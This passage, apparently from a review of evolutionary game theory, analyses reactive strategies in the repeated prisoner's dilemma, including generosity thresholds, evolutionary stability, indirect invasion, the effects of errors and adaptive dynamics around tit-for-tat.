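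Errors have a similar effect, because they make the partner's response depend less on the player's move. At an error rate of ε, the responsiveness of (1, q) falls from 1 − q to (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), and in an endless game the threshold for q falls to 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.66 at an error rate of 1% and 0.58 at 10%.

The opening move also matters more in a short game. A player who cooperates in the first round does so before the other player has done anything, so a defector always benefits, which is why the threshold is lower in short games. But opening with defection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone in the die game defects in the first round and then plays (1, 0.5). Two such players start cooperating only gradually and expect about 8.57 each over the whole game, instead of 12. A mutant who cooperates from the start expects 9 against them, by paying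 1 in each of six rounds and receiving 3 in the five after the first. So a partner strategy has to open with cooperation, and a defector strategy has to open with defection.

A stricter test is whether players would want to retaliate when the time comes. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if following the strategy is the best choice after every possible history, including those that would never occur if the players followed it. TFT usually fails this test. It calls for retaliation after a defection, but another TFT player in the die game will answer cooperation with cooperation. Cooperating despite the defection lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and raises the expected payoff from the next round by 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, so retaliating is a mistake.

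Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that a pair of TFT players is in subgame-perfect equilibrium only if the payoffs and the discount factor (the weight on the next round, equivalent to δ) match exactly. In the donation game, this happens at δ = c/b, where every reply to TFT does equally well. With Axelrod's payoffs, it never happens. Kalai and colleagues also showed that among such equilibria in which at least one player uses a deterministic reactive strategy, only constant defection by both survives small changes in the discount factor. They therefore doubted that the others are reasonable solutions.

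Probabilistic strategies do a little better, since an equalizer passes the test whenever r is exactly c/(δb), as with (1, 0.6) in the die game. But it stops being subgame perfect if δ changes at all, so it is just as fragile. The criticism applies most strongly to players who think through each situation afresh. It applies less to a population in which people copy whole strategies, although errors do produce the histories in question, which is one reason a population can still lose a cooperative equilibrium.

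The threshold also assumes that people compare average payoffs when they decide whom to copy. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe considered players who remember only the payoff from their last round. A defector among (1, q) players got either 3 or 0 in that round, while the residents got 2. If players nearly always copy whoever did better, cooperation is stable when the defector is more likely to have got 0 than 3. This gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(2δ), which is close to 1/2 in a very long game, whatever the values of b and c. It allows less generosity than the usual threshold when b is more than twice c, and more when b is less than twice c.

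### More than two actions

People can often do more than help or refuse. They might help a little, or pay to punish someone. Lesigang and colleagues extended the three classes of equilibrium to any finite number of actions in June 2026, for games that are additive. Let S be a set of actions, such as "help fully" and "help a little". They proved that a reactive strategy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when some set S meets these conditions:

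- In response to any action in S, the strategy plays only actions in S.
- If long-run play depends on the opening move, the opening move leads the players into S.
- Opponents who always play the same action from S all earn the same against the strategy.
- Opponents who always play an action outside S earn no more than that.

With two actions, S can be cooperation alone (the partners), defection alone (the defectors) or both (the equalizers). There are seven possible sets with three actions and 1,023 with ten, although some classes may be empty in a particular game.

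The conditions cover only opponents who always play the same action, and the proof shows that these are enough. A reactive player's long-run behaviour and the payoffs depend only on how often the opponent plays each action, so any opponent earns the same as one who picks actions at random with the same frequencies. That payoff is a weighted average of what the constant strategies earn, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best constant strategy.

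The same reasoning applies when the strategy meets itself. Two players using (0.9, 0.3) cooperate 75% of the time. Against this strategy ALLC earns 1.7 and ALLD earns 0.9, so each player earns 0.75 × 1.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 1.5. This is less than ALLC earns, so the strategy is not an equilibrium. A strategy can earn as much against itself as the best constant opponent earns against it only if, in self-play, it never uses an action that would earn less when played constantly. Checking this condition avoids calculating the strategy's payoff against itself, which is laborious when there are many actions.

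Lesigang and colleagues applied the theorem to a donation game with a third, moderate action. Full cooperation costs 1 and gives the partner 3, while moderate help costs 0.5 and gives 2. A strategy that sustains full cooperation must always return it. After a defection, it can give back a benefit of at most 2 on average, either by cooperating fully two-thirds of the time and otherwise refusing, as before, or by giving moderate help every time. After moderate help, it can give back up to 2.5 on average.

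If the third action is a punishment instead, full cooperation becomes easier to sustain. Suppose a player can give up 1 to take 3 away from the partner, and answers each defection with either cooperation or punishment. Defection brings no gain as long as the player forgives at most five defections in six, compared with two in three when the only alternative is to refuse help. Mutual punishment is never an equilibrium, since a player could always do better by doing nothing.

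To see which equilibria a population would adopt, Lesigang and colleagues simulated 100 players who copy strategies that earn more. At each of 10^8 steps, one player switched to a random reactive strategy, which then either took over the population or died out before the next arrived. The researchers varied the benefit of full cooperation from 2.2 to 4 and kept the other values fixed. A random strategy never meets the equilibrium conditions exactly, so they counted strategies that came within 0.05 for probabilities and 0.2 for payoffs.

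When full cooperation brought only a small benefit, the population spent most of its time at equilibria in which everyone helped moderately. As the benefit rose, equilibria with full cooperation replaced them. The other classes were rare. This is partly because random change produces some kinds of equilibrium more easily than others. At a benefit of 3, a strategy that always answers full cooperation with full cooperation, and whose other responses are drawn at random, meets the remaining conditions for equilibrium about 61% of the time. The figure is about 34% for a strategy that always answers moderate help with moderate help, and under 1% for one that always answers defection with defection. This probably explains why the researchers did not observe equilibria of mutual defection in this game.

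The other factor is how well an equilibrium resists mutants. The researchers generated 100 equilibria of each class and tested each against 100,000 random mutants. With a benefit of 3, mutants invaded the moderate equilibria least often. With a benefit of 3.5, they invaded moderate and fully cooperative equilibria at similar rates, so full cooperation must be more common at that benefit because it arises more easily.

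Equalizers were scarce because mutants invaded them more often than they invaded any other class. Every mutant earns the same payoff as the residents, so selection does not act against a mutant while it is rare. Equalizers have as many free parameters as the classes that use a single action, so a lack of free parameters does not explain their scarcity.

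## Is any cooperative strategy evolutionarily stable?

The partner strategies (1, q) are equilibria, but an evolutionarily stable strategy must also meet a second condition. If a mutant does as well against the strategy as the strategy does against itself, the strategy must do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. No cooperative reactive strategy meets this condition against every such mutant, but the reason depends on whether players make mistakes.

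### Cooperators who look alike

When nobody makes mistakes, TFT, GTFT and ALLC players all open with cooperation and never see a defection, so they earn 2 per round with each other. An ALLC mutant therefore earns the same as TFT against TFT players. The tie-breaker compares their payoffs against ALLC, and these are also equal. So TFT is not an ESS, and neither is any other strategy (1, q).

ALLD is not evolutionarily stable either. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner. It never starts cooperating with a defector or another suspicious player, so everyone in a population of ALLD and suspicious players earns 0. Grim notes some confusion in the literature about this, since neither TFT nor ALLD is an ESS in Maynard Smith's sense. Axelrod called them "collectively stable", which only means that no mutant does better than the residents, as in a Nash equilibrium.

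Ties like these may be common in practice. People who learn by copying see each other's moves but not the rules behind them. A newcomer among TFT players sees only cooperation and could easily conclude that the rule is always to cooperate. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, add that a readiness to retaliate may decay if nobody has to use it.

This drift doesn't change anyone's payoff until a defector arrives. A rare ALLD player then earns 3 times the population's average generosity q, while the cooperators still earn about 2. ALLD therefore spreads once average generosity exceeds 2/3. A rare ALLD player does equally well whether every player forgives 70% of defections or 70% of the players forgive all of them and the rest forgive none. In Sigmund's die game, a defector earns 3 from a TFT player and 18 from an ALLC player, while cooperators earn 12 with each other. Defectors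 therefore earn more than cooperators once more than 60% of the players use ALLC.

### Two mutants at once

*No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) traces the finding that the repeated game has no evolutionarily stable strategy to a 1984 paper by Selten and Hammerstein. The finding matters because a mutant that behaves exactly like the residents can gain an advantage if a different mutant is present at the same time, as *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Boyd and Lorberbaum, 1987) showed.

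Their example starts with a population of TFT players. A few switch to tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and a few others to suspicious tit-for-tat. The table gives the expected payoffs over a whole game to the strategy in each row, again in the die game with b = 3 and c = 1:

| | TFT | Tit-for-two-tats | Suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 12 | 12 | 4.9 |
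| Tit-for-two-tats | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Suspicious TFT | 7.1 | 13 | 0 |

TFT retaliates against the suspicious player's opening defection, and the two then alternate between cooperating and defecting for the rest of the game. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the first defection, so both players cooperate from the second round onwards. Tit-for-two-tats earns 9 from the suspicious player, nearly twice what TFT earns, and does as well as TFT against everyone else. It therefore has the highest payoff in the population, however few mutants there are. TFT players lose payoff by punishing the suspicious players, while tit-for-two-tats players benefit from living among punishers without taking that loss.

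A reactive strategy can do the same. A player using (1, 0.5) has an expected payoff of about 8 against the suspicious player, because cooperating once after a defection ends the alternation.

Tit-for-two-tats keeps its advantage only while suspicious players are around, and they do badly among TFT players. Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, suggests that mutation could keep reintroducing them in small numbers. If tit-for-two-tats does take over, it is not stable either, because a suspicious player's first defection goes unpunished, so that player earns 13 while the residents earn 12.

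Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument covers every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomizes. Any such strategy must prescribe a response to some move that never occurs among the residents. We can design one mutant that makes this move and rewards the response the residents don't give, and a second that gives the rewarded response but otherwise behaves like the residents. The second mutant ties with the residents but does better than they do against the first mutant, if there are enough future rounds for the reward to matter. According to Brembs, the proof applies whenever the chance of another round is above the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). Both are 1/3 in the donation game, which is also the threshold above which TFT makes cooperation worthwhile.

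Brembs also reports that in 1994 Lorberbaum extended the result to strategies that randomize. Ties still occur with these strategies because, in equilibrium, a player who sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects in the same situation must do equally well with either move. Otherwise, the player would do better by dropping the worse one. A mutant that always makes one of the two moves in that situation therefore ties with the residents. The equalizer (2/3, 1/3), where ALLD ties and then wins the tie-breaker, is an extreme case.

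### Weaker kinds of stability

Bendor and Swistak accepted these results but argued that the stability requirement was too strict. In a repeated game, a mutant that behaves like the residents will never die out, so the residents can at best maintain their share of the population. Bendor and Swistak call a strategy weakly stable if its share does not fall once it is common enough.

Whether TFT is stable in this sense depends on how people change strategies. Suppose 98% of the population play TFT, 1% play tit-for-two-tats and 1% are suspicious. Their expected payoffs in the die game are 11.93, 11.97 and 7.08 respectively. If everyone copies the most successful strategy, the whole population switches to tit-for-two-tats in the next generation. But under the replicator equation, a strategy grows when it earns more than the population average, which is 11.88 here. TFT's share therefore also grows,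 slightly more slowly than that of tit-for-two-tats, while the suspicious players' share shrinks.

The condition for stability under the replicator equation is slightly weaker than the ESS condition. For every mutant that ties with the residents, the residents must do at least as well against the mutant as mutants do among themselves. García and van Veelen call such strategies neutrally stable. Under the replicator equation, a neutrally stable strategy resists a small mixture of different mutants just as it resists a single kind. Kuhn (2025) explains how the various definitions are related in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*.

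Without errors, a strategy (1, q) is neutrally stable if q is below the threshold. Only mutants that cooperate fully with the residents can earn as much against them as the residents earn against each other. The residents earn 2 against these mutants, and no mutant can earn more than 2 against its own kind. At the threshold, ALLD also ties, but the strategy is not neutrally stable because the residents earn less against ALLD than ALLD earns against itself.

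Cooperative strategies can therefore be neutrally stable, but so can ALLD, and Kuhn notes that strategies at every level of cooperation from 0% to 100% can meet the condition. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) argued that part of Axelrod's evolutionary account is false, but that retaliatory strategies of conditional cooperation need the smallest share of the population to become stable under a standard evolutionary process, while pure defection is the least robust. In the die game, for example, TFT does at least as well as ALLD with just over 10% of the population, whereas ALLD needs more than 90% to do as well as TFT.

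Bendor and Swistak also looked for strategies that are stable under any process in which more successful strategies spread faster. They proved that, in any repeated two-person game of strategic interest with a long enough future, no pure strategy is stable in this sense if it considers only its own history with each partner. It must also take into account how its partner treats other people.

One rule that succeeds is what they call conformity. It treats everyone as a friend at first, cooperates with friends and defects against foes. Anyone who defects against a friend or cooperates with a foe becomes a foe permanently. In Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, the suspicious player becomes a foe after the first round, and the tit-for-two-tats player becomes one after cooperating with the suspicious player in the second. Players therefore no longer benefit from free riding on other people's punishment.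 The rule depends on everyone knowing how everyone else has behaved, which is plausible in a village but much less so among strangers. It also relies on people never making mistakes, since a single mistake would make a friend a foe forever.

### Stepping stones out of every equilibrium

ALLD can't invade TFT directly, but it can invade indirectly once ALLC, which ties with TFT, has become common. Neutral stability doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't determine what the population will look like after a long period of drift.

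García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium can be invaded indirectly when the chance of another round is large enough. Some mutant can always drift in without any disadvantage and give a second mutant a selective advantage. Their result covers a broad class of repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

Populations can also move from defection to cooperation. In García and van Veelen's example, suspicious tit-for-tat drifts into an ALLD population, and then a second mutant appears that cooperates in the first two rounds and copies its partner afterwards. In the die game, this mutant loses about 1.8 to an ALLD player but earns 9 from a suspicious player, who answers cooperation with cooperation from the second round onwards. Since the residents earn nothing from each other, the mutant spreads once more than about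 17% of the population are suspicious players.

To test whether evolution follows these paths, García and van Veelen simulated strategies written as small machines. Each machine has a list of states, a move for each state, and a rule for which state to enter next. A mutation could add a state, delete one, or change a move or a transition, so any such strategy could eventually arise from any other. One run had 512 players, an average of four rounds per game and one mutation per 10,000 individuals. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, which is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 plus one point per round. The average payoff swung between the levels of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

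García and van Veelen concluded that more sophisticated strategies will not end these cycles, and that the level of cooperation depends more on the kinds of mutation that arise than on how sophisticated the strategies are. In the simulations of an earlier working paper from the same project, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), populations moved from one equilibrium to the next through indirect invasions. The way these invasions work implies that the population is still somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average.

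*In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) shows that if using a more complicated strategy slightly reduces a player's payoff, ALLD gains a uniform invasion barrier, meaning that any mutant dies out if its share of the population is below some threshold that is the same for all mutants. No equilibrium with more cooperation can resist indirect invasion. The reduction in payoff breaks ties in favour of simpler strategies. Suspicious tit-for-tat can no longer drift into a population of ALLD because it is more complicated, while ALLC now has an advantage over TFT because it is simpler.

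### What errors change

All of the ties above depend on some situations never arising. With errors, every situation arises sooner or later, so a TFT player and an ALLC player no longer behave alike. If errors keep the actual probabilities p and q between ε and 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01, the most reciprocal strategies are (0.99, q), ALLC is (0.99, 0.99) and ALLD is (0.01, 0.01). The generosity threshold, where r = 1/3, is then q = 0.657.

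The table gives payoffs per round in an endless game in which nearly everyone uses (0.99, q):

| Residents' q | Residents earn | ALLC mutant earns | ALLD mutant earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (TFT) | 1.000 | 1.951 | 0.049 |
| 0.1 | 1.818 | 1.953 | 0.317 |
| 0.5 | 1.961 | 1.965 | 1.505 |
| 0.657 (threshold) | 1.970 | 1.970 | 1.970 |
| 0.8 | 1.975 | 1.974 | 2.396 |

Below the threshold, ALLC earns more than the residents, and so does any mutant that is a little more generous than they are. For instance, a (0.99, 0.2) mutant earns 1.869 among (0.99, 0.1) residents, who earn 1.818. Without errors, these mutants could only drift into the population. With errors, selection favours them, so the strategies below the threshold are not even Nash equilibria. The advantage is large among TFT players and tiny at q = 0.5, where the residents already recover from most mistakes.

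At the threshold, the residents are equalizers, so every mutant earns as much against them as they earn against each other. Stability then depends on the second ESS condition, which requires the residents to do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Against an ALLD mutant, the residents cooperate 66% of the time and get help only when the mutant slips, so they earn 3 × 0.01 − 0.66 = −0.63 per round. Two ALLD players earn 0.02 each from their occasional slips, so the condition fails. If 1% of the population use ALLD, they earn about 0.0065 more per round than the residents, and this small advantage grows as they spread. Sigmund's generous tit-for-tat, with q exactly at the threshold, is therefore not an ESS with or without errors.

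The other equalizers lose the tie-breaker to ALLD in the same way. Everywhere else in the square, more cooperative mutants have an advantage if r is above 1/3, and less cooperative mutants do if r is below 1/3. The one exception is ALLD, because no mutant can be less cooperative than it.

ALLD is the only reactive ESS in the donation game. Every reactive mutant earns strictly less against ALLD than ALLD earns against itself, because errors have removed the ties that allowed drift among defectors. Two ALLD players occasionally help each other by accident, and a mutant that returns such help lowers its own payoff and gets nothing in return. A TFT mutant earns about 0.01 per round among ALLD players, who earn 0.02.

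*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* reaches the same answer with a different argument, and lets mutants use the whole history of the game. It argues that the earlier impossibility proofs may be a mathematical technicality, since they rely on players who can come arbitrarily close to certainty in their moves. If every probability has to lie between ε and 1 − ε, an ESS can use only these two extreme values, whatever has happened before. This rules out every generous strategy with an intermediate q, so the only reactive strategies left are the four corners of the square. ALLC and reverse tit-for-tat lose to ALLD, and TFT loses to ALLC.

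The paper also finds that, when ε is small enough, exactly three strategies based on the last round alone are stable: ALLD, Grudge and Pavlov. Grudge generally cooperates only after both players cooperated, and Pavlov generally cooperates after both made the same move. Both depend on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, so errors allow a cooperative ESS, but not within the family (p, q).

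### Why reacting to the last move is not enough

Robert Boyd had already shown in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that when players make errors, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

 

When players sometimes make errors, every sequence of moves eventually occurs. If a strategy is the only best reply to itself after every sequence, a mutant that would act differently after even one of them will eventually do so and get a lower payoff.

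No cooperative reactive strategy can meet this condition. Whether cooperating raises a player's payoff against a reactive partner does not depend on what has happened before. If it does, the player should cooperate even after a defection, so a strategy that sometimes retaliates is not the best reply to itself. If cooperating lowers the payoff, only ALLD is the best reply to itself. If it makes no difference, mutants do as well as the resident strategy.

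A reactive player responds the same way to an unprovoked defection and a justified punishment. Contrite tit-for-tat distinguishes the two by tracking each player's standing. Everyone begins in good standing. A player who defects without justification falls into bad standing and regains good standing by cooperating. Defection is justified only when the player is in good standing and the partner is in bad standing, and a contrite player defects only then.

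Suppose player 1 defects by mistake in round 3. In round 4, player 2 retaliates and keeps good standing, while player 1 cooperates to make amends. Player 1 does not retaliate in round 5 because player 2's defection was justified, so both cooperate from then on. Two TFT players would have taken turns defecting until the next mistake.

In the die game, we can check that each move is the best one, leaving further mistakes aside:

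- When both players are in good standing, cooperating leads to an expected total of 12. Defecting once and then making amends leads to 10.5.
- A player in bad standing expects 9 from making amends at once and 7.5 from putting it off for a round.
- A player in good standing whose partner is in bad standing expects 13 from retaliating and 12 from letting the mistake pass.

Retaliating pays in the last case because the partner accepts it. A TFT player who retaliates sets off another defection in return.

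Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found that contrite tit-for-tat is as good as TFT at invading a population of defectors, and much better at recovering from mistaken moves when it plays against itself. But it is vulnerable to errors of perception. If player 2 wrongly believes that player 1 has defected, the two disagree about who is in good standing. Player 2 retaliates, player 1 sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and they end up taking turns defecting, as TFT players do after an error. The strategy therefore suits settings where people sometimes make mistaken moves but can agree on what happened.

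It is one of many stable strategies with a longer memory. The review *Game theory in biology* concludes that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has many relatively simple evolutionarily stable strategies when players make mistakes, but that it is less clear whether the game describes typical interactions in nature.

### Stability against defectors alone

A weaker requirement is that a strategy resist ALLD rather than every mutant. A strategy (1, q) meets this requirement if q is below the threshold. Without errors, a lone defector earns 2 less per round than the residents when they play TFT (q = 0), 0.5 less at q = 0.5 and only 0.05 less at q = 0.65. Selection removes rare defectors from all three populations, but much more slowly at q = 0.65.

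The same is true of strategies that do not always return cooperation, if r is above 1/3 and q is above 0. For example, defectors cannot invade residents who use (0.9, 0.3), but ALLC can, so these residents are not in equilibrium.

*Subduing always defecting mutants by multiplayer reactive strategies* (2021) applies this narrower test to groups of different sizes, calling a strategy evolutionarily stable against ALLD if it meets the ESS conditions with ALLD as the only mutant. The region of the square that passes shrinks as groups get larger. Strategies that often fail to return cooperation drop out faster than generous ones, so generous strategies make up a larger share of those that remain.

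## Where does evolution by small steps come to rest?

The stability tests so far start with a population that already uses a given strategy, so they do not show which strategies a population would reach. If every mutant differs only slightly from the residents, we can work out the population's whole path across the square of reactive strategies. Without errors, each path is an arc of a circle centred on TFT, and its endpoint depends mainly on how far from TFT it starts.

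### Following the payoff gradient

Adaptive dynamics is a model in which everyone uses the same strategy and mutants differ from it only slightly. A successful mutant's strategy spreads to the whole population and remains until another successful mutant replaces it. When the steps are tiny, the population follows a smooth path in the direction that raises a mutant's payoff fastest. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, trace the equation for this path to 1990 work by Josef Hofbauer and Karl Sigmund. LaPorte and Nowak credit the analysis of reactive strategies to a 1990 paper by Nowak and Sigmund.

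Suppose the residents use (p, q) and a mutant raises its own p by a small amount. Three things determine how much it gains:

- The mutant uses p only after its partner has cooperated, which happens in a share q/(1 − r) of rounds. It uses q in the remaining share, (1 − p)/(1 − r).
- An extra act of cooperation makes the partner more likely to cooperate in the next round, by r, which makes the mutant more likely to cooperate in the round after that, by r². The total is 1 + r² + r⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − r²) acts.
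- Each act costs c and brings back br.

Multiplying these gives the speed at which p changes, and the same reasoning works for q:

dp/dt = q(br − c)/K and dq/dt = (1 − p)(br − c)/K, where K = (1 − r)(1 − r²).

With b = 3 and c = 1, residents using (0.9, 0.3) have r = 0.6 and K = 0.256, so dp/dt is 0.94 and dq/dt is 0.31. These rates are consistent with the payoff formula, which gives residents 1.5 per round, a (0.91, 0.3) mutant about 0.0095 more, and a (0.9, 0.31) mutant about 0.0031 more. Raising p increases a mutant's payoff about three times as much as raising q by the same amount, because the residents cooperate in 75% of rounds and defect in 25%.

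The factor K affects how fast a population moves but not its route. K is very small near TFT, where one act of cooperation affects many later rounds. A population at (0.99, 0.01) moves about 35 times as fast as one at (0.9, 0.3).

These payoffs assume that games last long enough for behaviour to settle. Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) defend this assumption in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, noting that payoffs reach 95% of their long-run values in fewer than ten rounds. This is a fair approximation over most of the square but not near TFT. When two residents meet, the effect of their opening moves falls by 95% in about nine rounds at r = 0.7, but in about 150 rounds at r = 0.98.

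### Circles around tit-for-tat

The two equations differ only in that one contains q and the other contains 1 − p. These are also a strategy's vertical and horizontal distances from TFT at (1, 0). By Pythagoras, the square of the direct distance is (1 − p)² + q², and it changes at the rate

−2(1 − p) dp/dt + 2q dq/dt = 2(br − c)/K × [−(1 − p)q + q(1 − p)] = 0.

The population therefore moves along an arc at a constant distance from TFT. TFT is a special case, because without errors the long-run payoff of two TFT players depends on their opening moves.

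If r is above c/b, both p and q rise and the residents cooperate more and more with each other. If r is below c/b, both fall and cooperation declines. LaPorte and Nowak note that no path leads into or out of the cooperative region. A path that reaches the border stops there, because the speeds of p and q are both zero.

The arcs are the same for every game with two players and two actions, not only the donation game. Mandal and colleagues derived the equations for this general case, and the equations again contain the factors q and 1 − p, each multiplied by the same expression. The payoffs therefore determine only which way a population moves along its arc and where it stops.

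### Where the paths stop

The population can come to rest at three kinds of strategy:

- On the right-hand edge, where p = 1, any strategy with q up to 1 − c/b is fixed. Since q multiplies 1 − p, which is zero, q doesn't change. Selection pushes p upwards or not at all, but p is already at its maximum.
- On the bottom edge, where q = 0, any strategy with p up to c/b is fixed. Here p doesn't change, and q can't fall any further.
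- On the line r = c/b, every strategy is fixed because cooperating brings back exactly what it costs.

These are the partners, defectors and equalizers that make up the Nash equilibria. In general, a fixed strategy need not be a Nash equilibrium, because it only has to withstand mutants that are close to it. Every fixed reactive strategy is one, however, because an opponent's payoff changes linearly with how often the opponent cooperates. If a large change in that rate would raise the payoff, so would a small change in the same direction.

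On the line r = c/b, some strategies attract nearby populations and others repel them. When a population moves along its arc towards more cooperation, p rises in proportion to q and q rises in proportion to 1 − p, so r changes in proportion to p + q − 1. If p + q is below 1, more cooperation lowers r, so a population that becomes slightly too cooperative has r below c/b, and selection returns it to the line. If p + q is above 1, more cooperation raises r, so a small departure from the line grows.

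Residents cooperate half the time when p + q = 1, so the attracting equalizers are those whose users cooperate with each other less than half the time. When b = 3 and c = 1, the dividing point is the equalizer (2/3, 1/3). Populations on its arc approach it from below, but if they get past it, they continue to full cooperation.

ALLD can still invade these equalizers, even though they attract nearby populations. Selection pulls the population back to the line only after everyone has moved slightly off it.

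### Three starting points

Here are three paths for b = 3 and c = 1:

| Start | Distance from TFT | End | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.316 | (1, 0.316) | 75% | 100% |
| (0.5, 0.1) | 0.510 | (0.529, 0.196) | 17% | 29% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | (0.293, 0) | 50% | 0% |

For a population that starts at (0.9, 0.3), r is 0.6 and the arc never reaches the line of equalizers, so the population arrives at the right-hand edge. Its final generosity equals its initial distance from TFT. The same is true of every path that ends in full cooperation, so a population that starts close to TFT ends up cooperative but not very forgiving.

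A population that starts at (0.5, 0.1) has r = 0.4, and its cooperation rises at first. But q rises faster than p, so r falls, and the population stops at the equalizer (0.529, 0.196), where r is 1/3. Two residents there earn 0.59 each per round, compared with 2 under full cooperation. The same arc crosses the line of equalizers again at (0.804, 0.471), which is unstable. Populations that start slightly above and slightly below this point both cooperate about 70% of the time at first, but the one above moves to (1, 0.51) and full cooperation, while the one below falls back to (0.529, 0.196).

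At (0.5, 0.5), players ignore what their partners do, so cooperating brings nothing back. Both probabilities fall until q, the probability of cooperating after a partner defects, reaches zero. Residents would still return a partner's cooperation 29% of the time, but nobody cooperates in the first place.

The outcome depends mostly on how far from TFT the population starts. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, every path that starts less than 0.47 from TFT leads to full cooperation, and every path that starts more than 0.67 away leads to full defection. Paths that start in between can end at full cooperation or at an equalizer. If we pick the starting strategy at random from the square, the population ends in full cooperation about 20% of the time, at an equalizer 15% of the time and in full defection 65% of the time. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the figures are 36%, 27% and 36%.

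Each endpoint on the two edges attracts a population only along the arc that ends there. Suppose everyone uses (1, 0.3) and p then falls to 0.95. Selection moves the population to (1, 0.304), which is slightly more generous than before. If only q changes, selection does not act on the change, so generosity can drift. If q drifts past the threshold, to 0.7, any decrease in p leads the population to (0.3, 0), where nobody cooperates.

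### How errors move the resting points

Errors keep p from rising above 1 − ε, so generosity is no longer free to drift. With p at 1 − ε,

dq/dt = ε(br − c)/K,

which is positive as long as r is above c/b. Selection therefore raises generosity until r = c/b, at

q = 1 − ε − c/b.

With ε = 0.01, b = 3 and c = 1, the resting point is (0.99, 0.657), the generous tit-for-tat strategy exactly at the threshold.

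Selection raises q slowly. At (0.99, 0.3), selection for higher q is only about a thirtieth as strong as the selection that keeps p at its maximum, since residents defect about once for every thirty times they cooperate. If errors are ten times rarer, q rises about ten times more slowly. Errors also remove fixed points from the bottom edge. When q can't fall below ε, p keeps falling for every strategy there with r below c/b, so ALLD is the only defector that remains fixed. Errors don't move the equalizers between the two edges.

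Wolfe and Plotkin proved that the GTFT point is the only place on the upper edge of p where selection on q stops, even if players on that edge differ in generosity. A player benefits from being more generous exactly when the opponent's r is above c/b. But less forgiving players gain more from meeting highly responsive opponents than more forgiving players do, so two players with different values of q can't both be at rest.

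The GTFT point is stable only from below. Compare two populations that start on either side of it, again with 1% errors:

- At (0.99, 0.65), r is 0.34. Generosity rises to 0.657 and stays there.
- At (0.99, 0.66), r is 0.33, slightly below 1/3. Both probabilities fall, and the population follows an arc down to about (0.34, 0.01). It then moves slowly along the bottom of the square to ALLD at (0.01, 0.01). The payoff per round drops from 1.97 to 0.02.

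The fall is slow at first because br − c is close to zero, but nothing reverses it. Lowering p has the same effect as raising q because both reduce r. From the GTFT point, the population recovers from a small push only if the push lowers q by more than it lowers p, which holds for a quarter of the possible directions. Below the threshold, selection brings a cooperative population to the point where retaliation is only just strong enough to deter defection.

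### When players do not all move together

The collapse under adaptive dynamics depends on the assumption that the population is uniform. Wolfe and Plotkin studied learners who each adjust their own p and q in the direction that most increases their payoff against everyone else. If all the learners have the same strategy and learn at the same speed, they follow the equations of adaptive dynamics in finite steps. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that such a population never returns to GTFT once r is below c/b, provided the learning rate is not too high. With b = 3 and c = 1, the proof covers learning rates up to about 0.15.

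They then simulated 2,500 learners who began with strategies drawn at random from the whole square, using c/b = 1/2 and an error rate of 0.1%. When all learned at the same rate, the population ended at ALLD. When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it approached GTFT.

In both cases, forgiveness collapsed first, because cooperating with a random mixture of strategies earns less than defecting. Fast learners soon became defectors, so the slow learners were surrounded by defectors before they had changed much. Against ALLD, generosity lowers a player's payoff in nearly every round, but a high p barely lowers it because ALLD hardly ever cooperates. The slow learners therefore lost their generosity and kept much of their reciprocity. Once enough of them were close to TFT, returning cooperation earned more than defecting again, and the others went back to it.

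Variation in learning rates also helped populations recover. Wolfe and Plotkin started 250 learners at GTFT and moved a random share of them away from it by random amounts, repeating this 500 times for each type of population. Every learner returned to the maximum value of p in every run when learning rates varied, but none ever did when everyone learned at the same rate.

Wolfe and Plotkin found that a population approached something like GTFT even with equal learning rates when they added a little random noise to each step, although an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended up defecting. The result at GTFT is therefore fragile when the whole population moves together, and probably less fragile when its members differ.

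### Strategies that also use the player's own move

A strategy may also depend on the player's own move in the last round. It then has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, where the player's own move comes first. Reactive strategies have the same probability after CC as after DC, and the same after CD as after DD. LaPorte and colleagues worked out the adaptive dynamics of these four-probability strategies in the donation game.

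It has been proved that a strategy whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1 is fixed only if it is an equalizer. Equalizers form a line in the square of two-probability strategies and a two-dimensional plane in the four-dimensional cube.

To see where populations end up, they calculated the paths from 6,561 evenly spaced starting points, with a benefit ten times the cost, and stopped each path when it reached the boundary. The table compares their results with those for reactive strategies, which follow from the geometry of the arcs under the same stopping rule:

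| Where the path ends | Using both players' moves | Reactive strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 1,835 (28%) | 36% |
| Full defection | 1,375 (21%) | 15% |
| Equalizers | 387 (6%) | 27% |
| Other boundary points | 2,964 (45%) | 21% |

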